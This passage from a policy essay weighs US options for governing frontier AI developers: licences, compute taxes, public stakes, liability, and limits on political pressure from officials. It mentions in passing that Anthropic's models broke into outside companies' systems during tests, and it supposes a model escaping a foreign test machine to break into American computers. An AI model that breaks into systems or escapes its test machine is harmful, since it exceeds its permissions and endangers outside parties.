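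Pressure on broadcasters continued in January 2026, when the FCC warned that talk shows might have to give rival election candidates equal time. In February, Stephen Colbert of CBS said that the network's lawyers had stopped him from broadcasting an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate. CBS replied that it had only given him legal advice, but by either account the network was considering what the FCC might do.

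Even a rule written to be neutral can make broadcasters cautious. From 1949 to 1987 the FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that the share of AM stations devoted to news, talk and public affairs rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995, after the doctrine's repeal. This suggests that the doctrine had not been encouraging such programmes.

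The repeal was probably only part of the reason. AM stations were losing their music listeners to FM and needed something else to broadcast, and national talk shows were becoming cheap to distribute. FM stations also carried more news and talk, but the increase was much smaller. An increase in talk programming also doesn't mean that the programming became more balanced. Still, the study is a warning about neutrality rules for AI, because the cheapest way for a developer to comply could be to make its model refuse political questions or give useless answers.

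The best-known evidence on public ownership comes from a 2003 paper in which Simeon Djankov and three other economists examined who owned the largest newspapers and television stations in 97 countries. Countries with more state ownership had less press freedom and weaker political rights, most clearly where the state owned newspapers. A repressive government might both buy newspapers and jail journalists, so the correlation doesn't show that state ownership itself caused these problems. Britain's BBC, for example, is publicly owned but often broadcasts reports that ministers dislike. Still, in the countries where officials most wanted to control the news, owning newspapers was evidently a convenient way to do it.

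### Limits on what officials may ask

Limiting the regulator to a short, published list of dangers, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, is the simplest safeguard. However, the list will miss some dangers. For example, the hacking test in the June 2026 executive order would not have detected the recklessness behind Anthropic's break-ins. A legislator could let the regulator add a danger after public notice and, in an emergency, act on an unlisted one for a few weeks. Officials could abuse that emergency power, so it should expire unless a judge extends it.

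Legislators can also ban officials from linking an approval, a tax rating, a shareholder vote or a legal settlement to a model's answers on political, historical or economic questions. Such a ban would probably do little by itself. Federal law already prohibits the FCC from censoring broadcasters, but FCC chair Brendan Carr was able to pressure them without attaching a formal condition.

A ban on content conditions would also stop officials from dealing with some abuses. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Under a strict ban, a regulator could do nothing if a developer secretly made its model favour one candidate in an election. It would be better to require developers to publish their system prompts and any training instructions about political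 topics. Users could then judge the instructions without an official deciding which answers were neutral. The order on "woke AI" allows vendors to make much the same disclosures, and xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the incident.

Written reasons make a dishonest refusal harder to defend. In the Anthropic case, Lin could compare a thin memo with what the president and Hegseth had posted publicly. An official who made the same threat by telephone would leave much less evidence. The duty should therefore cover every contact in which an official asks for a change to a model, and both the company and the agency should have to log each one. Waiting a month or two to publish the log would keep security details from attackers while a fix was under way.

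A log also makes giving in more expensive for the company. If customers would learn that it had changed its model's answer on tariffs for an official, giving in might cost $1 billion in lost trust instead of $10 million. The threat of a three-month hold would then work only if the company saw at least a 25% chance that the official would carry it out. The log would do little harm to safety, since an official who wants a real fix has little reason to hide the request. But staff might raise fewer early, informal worries if they had to record each one, so the duty could exempt technical questions that don't ask for a change.

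### What courts can stop

The strongest legal protection comes from *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun-rights groups. The court held that officials may criticise views they dislike but may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress those views. Lin cited the decision when the government argued that its actions against Anthropic concerned only business.

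An official who offered to allow a model's release in return for a different answer about tariffs would probably violate the same principle. But the company would have to sue, and it would be unlikely to do so after giving in to protect a $4 billion release. Its users would struggle to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, people who said that officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts lost because they could not show that the pressure had caused the removals. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

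Courts have also not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic's chief executive had said about AI, but leaves open whether Claude's answers are protected. Congress could give developers and their employees a right to sue over any content condition, whether or not the answers count as speech.

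Courts can act fairly quickly when the evidence is public. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued and 27 days after the first announcements. At $44 million a day, a 27-day hold would cost the hypothetical developer about $1.2 billion, so the threat would still be worth making. Faster review would help, but suspending every refusal during a lawsuit would let a defective model go on sale before the court ruled. A safer rule would keep the refusal in force and give the judge two weeks to decide. The developer of a sound model would lose about $0.6 billion in that time.

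Judges also defer to officials on national security, as the appeals court did in September. A licensing law could limit this by requiring the government to show the judge its test results in private. If the government had no results to show, the judge would have less reason to defer.

### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For more than a century Congress tried to protect some regulators from politics by putting several members in charge, often from both parties, and often letting a president dismiss them only for good cause. The Federal Trade Commission usually had three members from the president's party and two from the other, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Trump dismissed both Democrats in March 2025. When the Supreme Court temporarily let one of the dismissals stand that September, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a president could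 now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to dismiss the leaders of an agency that enforces the law against private parties, because such an agency exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court kept the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the Fed's distinct history, which an AI regulator founded in 2027 would not have.

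The decision came 11 days after Senator Sanders introduced his bill, which would give seven commissioners the kind of protection that the court struck down. A court could easily see the commission as an arm of the executive, because it would get its shares through a compulsory tax and use them for goals set by Congress. Its defenders could argue that it would vote shares like any investor and would not enforce the law against anyone.

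According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or require more than a simple majority to approve an action. In a five-member licensing body split three to two, a four-vote rule would stop the president's party from holding back a model on its own.

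Requiring four of the five members to vote for a refusal would weaken safety decisions. If each member independently has an 80% chance of recognising the defect in the hypothetical model, a simple majority would vote to refuse the release about 94% of the time, but four members would agree only about 74% of the time. Catching the defect is worth $5 billion to society, so the four-vote rule would cost about $1 billion on average for each defective model. Requiring four votes only when the agency's scientists have not recommended a refusal would avoid most of that loss. But the court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking staff such as these scientists, so this protection could also fail.

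A president can still dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty. Under a four-vote rule, the three remaining members could then neither approve nor refuse a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act at all. If models may go on sale unless officials object, the president would have disabled the regulator. If every model needs approval, all releases would stop, and companies would press the White House to fill the seats, perhaps while also offering it favours.

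A president still can't dismiss federal judges, so a law could require the regulator to get a court's approval before refusing a license for more than a few weeks. Judges would be slower than commissioners and would know less about AI, but a company could ignore threats that an official couldn't carry out without a court.

### Shares without votes

A public fund could hold non-voting shares, which would remove its power to dismiss a chief executive over a model's answer about tariffs. The fund would also lose all the formal influence over safety that comes with ownership, including the power to obtain the three-month fix. The conflict of interest would remain, because a fund with a 50% stake would still lose $2 billion from the delay. Non-voting shares would not end informal pressure either, as the Intel chief executive's call to the commerce secretary about a share sale suggests.

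Some large investors already use mirror voting, which means they cast their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. A public fund could do this on everything except a short list of safety decisions, such as whether to release a model that has failed a test for dangerous abilities. The fund could then vote to have such a model fixed, but it could not use its own judgment to remove a chief executive who refused to change what a model says about tariffs. It also could not use its own judgment to remove one who had hidden a defect, unless the law added that decision to the list.

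## Combining the levers and putting them in order

The table compares the levers on the five tests, the three-month fix and the risk of political misuse. The versions compared are a public fund with half the votes, a flat 10% tax on computing power, a licence that developers need before release, and strict liability without a cap. Entries marked E rest on evidence, such as another industry's record or the text of a law or bill, and those marked A rest on argument, including arithmetic about the hypothetical developer.

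| | Voting stake | Flat compute tax | Release licence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions influenced | Only those that reach the board (A) | The amount of computing, because the tax ignores care (A) | Release, because approval comes then (E) | All of them, because any mistake can lead to a claim (A) |
| In time? | Too slow for an incident, because votes take weeks (A) | Before the run, but at the same rate for every model (A) | Before release, though reviews can take years (E) | After harm, though fear of claims starts earlier (E) |
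| What officials learn | A lot, because directors can ask for internal reports (A) | Only how much computing a company uses (E) | A lot if they run the tests, less if the company does (E) | Little until a victim sues (A) |
| Binding? | Usually, because many small shareholders never vote (A) | Companies must pay but need not take care (A) | Yes, if fines exceed the profit from early release (A) | Only up to what the company can pay (E) |
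| Who exercises it | Commissioners whom a president could probably dismiss (E) | Tax officials applying a fixed rate (E) | An agency in the Commerce Department (E) | Victims, judges and juries (E) |
| Three-month fix | Only if the release reaches the board (A) | No, because the tax is the same either way (A) | In 60% of cases, if tests catch the defect that often (A) | Yes, if victims recover more than 44% of the harm (A) |
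| Ease of politicisation | High, as China's 1% shares suggest (E) | Low, because officials have little to bargain with (A) | High, as in broadcasting (E) | Lower, though elected attorneys general can sue (E) |

There is better evidence about political misuse than about safety. Officials have used shares and approvals to press several companies since 2025, but nobody has yet measured whether a licence makes frontier models safer. No lever does well in every row, so legislators will probably want more than one. Some pairs strengthen each other, while others cancel each other's effects.

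### Using a tax to pay for the regulator

A flat compute tax wouldn't make the hypothetical developer fix its model, but it could pay for the people who would find the defect. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, has a budget of $11 million, according to a presentation by two officials of its parent agency (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The administration has requested $28 million for the 2027 financial year.

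A 10% tax on the developer's $3 billion training run would raise $300 million, enough to run CAISI at its present size for 27 years. A House draft bill from June would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A tax of about 3.3% on one such run a year would cover that.

Money is only part of CAISI's problem. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, whose offices asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6. Some people hope that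 being closer to the president will bring CAISI more money and attention. But a larger testing staff would be a weak check on political decisions if it reported to the people making them.

If CAISI kept all the receipts from a compute tax, it would lose $0.3 billion whenever it persuaded a developer to cancel a run like this one. Congress could instead pay it a fixed sum and send the rest to the Treasury. A House committee has already advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

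### Using incident reports in court

Licensing laws usually require developers to report incidents, and those reports can help victims sue. Under a negligence rule, the hypothetical developer skips the $4 billion fix because carelessness is hard to prove, which cuts its expected bill to $3.5 billion. If incident reports let victims prove carelessness in 60% of the cases the model caused, instead of half, the bill rises to $4.2 billion and the developer makes the fix.

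The House draft would require confidential channels for reporting critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Companies report more freely when people who may sue them can't see the reports, but that secrecy could also prevent victims from using the reports as evidence.

In American lawsuits over air crashes, victims can use the facts that federal investigators gather but not the investigators' conclusions about the cause. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise, giving victims and courts the facts of an incident while keeping the regulator's view of blame out of the trial.

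Congress should also define a reportable incident in the law itself. It passed a reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later officials had not settled which incidents count as critical. One clear case to start with is a model entering an outside system without permission.

### Trading lawsuits for oversight

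Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they accept oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that victims could not sue a developer certified by a private body over harm that a customer caused by misusing its model. They could still sue over the developer's own conduct, so the companies that Anthropic's models broke into during tests would keep their claims. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection.

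Ball compares AI to the telephone. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks making a developer pay for every misuse of intelligence would be even less reasonable. Judges and juries who know little about AI would also write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. One bad ruling could set American companies back by months in their competition with China.

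Lawsuits may also target the wrong company. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be the easiest company for someone harmed by Manus to sue, however small its share of the blame. Ball adds that victims receive only about half of what American defendants pay out in such cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

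The problem with the trade is that no inspector catches every defect. Suppose Congress attached a full liability shield to a mandatory licence, and the hypothetical developer's staff found the defect before the regulator tested the model. The regulator would have a 60% chance of finding it too.

| | Developer's expected cost if it keeps quiet | If it fixes first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with a full shield | $2.4bn | $4bn | Keep quiet |
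| Licence with negligence (victims recover 35%) | $3.8bn | $4bn | Keep quiet |
| Licence with strict liability for all the harm | $7bn | $5bn | Fix first |

With the shield, the developer keeps quiet, and the defective model goes on sale in the 40% of cases that the regulator misses.

Adding even a weak liability rule to a licence cuts the penalty needed to deter concealment from about $2.7 billion to about $0.33 billion.

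Ball's exceptions address part of this objection. A developer that knowingly hid a defect would probably lose its protection because of the deceit, if a victim could prove what its staff knew. But the shield would still protect a company that had never looked for the defect, so companies would have less reason to look. The comparison with phone companies is also weaker than it seems, because many providers of such basic services are heavily regulated, as Ball acknowledges, while his certification would be optional.

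Ball also suggests a narrower shield that would end above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. This version is much better. The hypothetical model's disaster would cost a thousand times that, so its developer would keep its full incentive to make the fix, while fraud victims could not sue over a chatbot that wrote a polite email. Those victims would still need compensation, which a compute tax could fund, just as a small tax on each dose funds awards under the vaccine scheme.

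### Public shares and damages

If a public fund owns half of a developer, it bears half of any damages the developer pays. If the hypothetical disaster happened and victims recovered the full $500 billion, the fund would lose $250 billion, more than half the value of its shares.

Liability and public ownership work well together before any harm occurs. A three-month delay to make a fix would cost a fund with a 50% stake $2 billion, but under full strict liability the fix would save it $4.5 billion in expected damages. Even a fund that sought only returns would vote for the fix, so liability would correct the main weakness of a profit-seeking mandate.

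After a disaster, the same stake would give the government a reason to limit victims' claims. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may become less willing to impose product-liability rules on it. Kalash proposes a passive fund outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The company would get no exemption from liability and no automatic rescue if it failed.

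Congress could write all of this into law, but a later Congress could repeal it just when claims became expensive. A smaller stake is a more reliable safeguard. A 5% fund would lose $25 billion in the same disaster, so Congress would have much less reason to rewrite the law.

### How soon each lever could take effect

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, but Congress can pass taxes and spending by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen count this as a significant advantage of taxing AI. Republicans used reconciliation for their 2017 tax law, which President Trump signed seven weeks after its introduction.

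| Instrument | Legal route in the United States | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Executive letter | The Commerce Department acts alone | Within days |
| Compute tax | A simple majority in both houses and the president's signature | Within months |
| Voting stake | Perhaps the same route, if Congress takes the shares as a tax | Within months |
| Licence | Usually 60 senators and the president's signature | About 18 months after passage for most of the SAFE AI Act, almost at once for its emergency orders |
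| Liability | State courts now, or a federal law with 60 senators | Incentives change when the law applies, but payment can take decades |

Senate rules let members strike from a reconciliation bill any provision that affects the budget only incidentally, so such a bill could pay for CAISI's testers but probably couldn't give them the power to refuse a release. Under the same rule, Senator Sanders's bill could keep the tax that gives the Treasury half of each company but lose the rules about who votes the shares and for what purpose. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

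Ordinary legislation has been slow. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in September that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking experts for comments in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

Lawsuits are slower still. The Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill until 2008. A developer that expects to pay in 19 years may still take care now, but its managers may not if they expect to have left by then.

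These differences suggest a rough order:

1. The administration publishes the categories of danger it tests for and starts logging its requests to developers. It needs no new law for this.
2. Congress passes a small compute tax through reconciliation and gives CAISI a fixed yearly sum from it.
3. Congress passes incident reporting, emergency stop orders with quick court review, and liability for catastrophic harm. These can apply immediately because they don't depend on tests that scientists have yet to develop.
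4. Licensing begins with conditions that inspectors can already check, such as isolated test machines. Approval of dangerous models follows once CAISI has enough staff.
5. Congress considers overriding state AI laws only after the federal system works.

The Institute for Security and Technology explains that overriding state laws should come last because Congress could do it on the day a bill passed, while the federal tests and standards might take years, leaving neither system in force. The June House draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The SAFE AI Act avoids this gap by letting states go further than the federal rules.

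The list omits a public stake because delaying one would do little harm to safety. Companies also have the strongest motive to offer shares while officials are deciding whether to allow their next release, which is a bad time for the government to accept them.

### Three packages in three situations

Legislators will vote on packages, so it is worth comparing three that use existing proposals:

- **The shield package** gives the public a passive 5% of each developer. Developers can choose private certification, which protects them from lawsuits over customers' misuse.
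- **The ownership package** gives a public commission half the votes, as in the Sanders bill. Victims rely on existing negligence law, and developers need no licence.
- **The licence package** requires approval for models with dangerous abilities and imposes strict liability for catastrophes. A flat compute tax pays for the regulator. Officials must log their requests, and a judge reviews each refusal within two weeks.

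| Situation | Shield package | Ownership package | Licence package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer underestimates a defect | It releases the model | It probably releases the model | The regulator stops it 60% of the time |
| Officials are hostile to one developer | Certification gives them little leverage, but export letters remain | They can threaten the managers' jobs | The developer can afford to refuse their demands |
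| Two developers race with the same defect | Both release | The fund could delay both, if the law allowed it | The regulator stops both 36% of the time, or up to 84% with cross-checks |

#### A careless developer

Suppose the hypothetical developer thinks its model has a 0.5% chance of disaster when the true figure is 2%. It then expects the fix to prevent only $2.25 billion of harm, so it won't pay $4 billion for the fix even if it is strictly liable for all the harm.

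Under the shield package, this developer could skip certification or look for a lenient certifier. The White House may allow an even looser arrangement, in which industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Under the ownership package, public directors could ask questions, but they would probably see the company's own estimate of the risk. Only the licence package puts independent testers between the developer and its customers, though it would wrongly delay some sound models.

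#### A hostile government

The ownership package is the most dangerous in this situation, because managers who refused to change a model's answers about tariffs could lose their jobs. Under the shield package, officials could threaten to withdraw a certifier's authorisation. Carrying out the threat would remove legal protection from every developer the certifier covered, including those friendly to the government, so it would be a poor way to put pressure on one company.

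The licence package has two safeguards that work well together. Quick court review cuts the cost of a wrongly refused licence to about $0.6 billion, and the log raises the cost of giving in to an official's demand to perhaps $1 billion. Refusing the demand is then cheaper, even if the company is certain that the official will carry out the threat to hold up a release. Without these safeguards, the package would look almost as dangerous as the ownership package.

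This protection fails if officials can avoid the judge by sending an export letter instead. The law should make the licence and its emergency orders the only way to stop a domestic release on safety grounds. But this could replace a broad power with a narrow one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Congress should give up the letters only if the new power covers serious risks that are not imminent.

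#### A race between developers

Suppose a delay would cost the hypothetical developer $10 billion, of which $6 billion would go to a rival whose model has the same defect. Under the shield package, both companies release their models.

Public ownership has an advantage here. A fund that owned half of both companies would lose $5 billion on one and gain $3 billion on the other, a net loss of $2 billion, so it would care much less about which company won. It could also delay both models, but the Sanders bill's clause against coordinating competitors might forbid that.

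If two rival models share a defect, a licensing regulator that catches 60% of defects would stop both models only 36% of the time, assuming its chances of catching each were independent. It would stop just one of them 48% of the time, and many customers would then move to the other defective model. After finding a defect, the regulator should therefore check every rival's model for it, including those already on sale. If it always found the defect once it knew what to look for, it would stop both models 84% of the time.

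### When development moves abroad or the weights are public

A developer that moved its training abroad would avoid an American tax on chips or training, saving $0.3 billion on the hypothetical run. That may be enough to justify moving a computing contract but probably not a whole company. The developer would still need a licence to sell to American customers, as a foreign drug company does, and American victims could still sue it if it had property in the United States. A legislator worried about relocation should therefore, where possible, attach duties to selling a model in the country rather than to training one there.

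Accidents during testing are an exception. A model that escaped from a test machine in another country could break into American computers before its developer had sold anything, and American inspectors would have no right to examine the machine without an agreement with the other government.

All four levers are much weaker once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights:

- An ownership stake in American companies gives no vote over the foreign one.
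- A compute tax misses people who run the model on their own machines.
- A licence can stop American companies from hosting the model, but officials can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded.
- A court can award damages, but victims may have nobody within reach to collect from.

Strict American rules could make this problem worse. Ball argues that any liability rule would amount to strict liability for developers that publish weights, because a company that keeps its model private can always add more safeguards. American developers might then stop publishing weights, and users who wanted a downloadable model would choose a foreign one with fewer safeguards. Legislators could reduce this effect by applying the strictest rules only to models with dangerous abilities.

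Costs also fall quickly. Ball estimated in 2025 that any given ability would become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, another developer could match a $3 billion model for $300 million a year later and $30 million the year after. A licence would then hold back a dangerous ability for perhaps a year or two, though that could be long enough for software companies to repair the flaws that a hacking model would exploit.

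Governments could try to keep control through the chips. Ball describes hardware that would check whether a chip was running a model for malicious purposes, even if the model's weights had been downloaded. But Ball rejects the idea for domestic use because it would put a deliberate security weakness into every advanced chip and might let the government watch all the computing done on it. Officials could then find out which political questions people were asking their chatbots, without needing a developer's cooperation.
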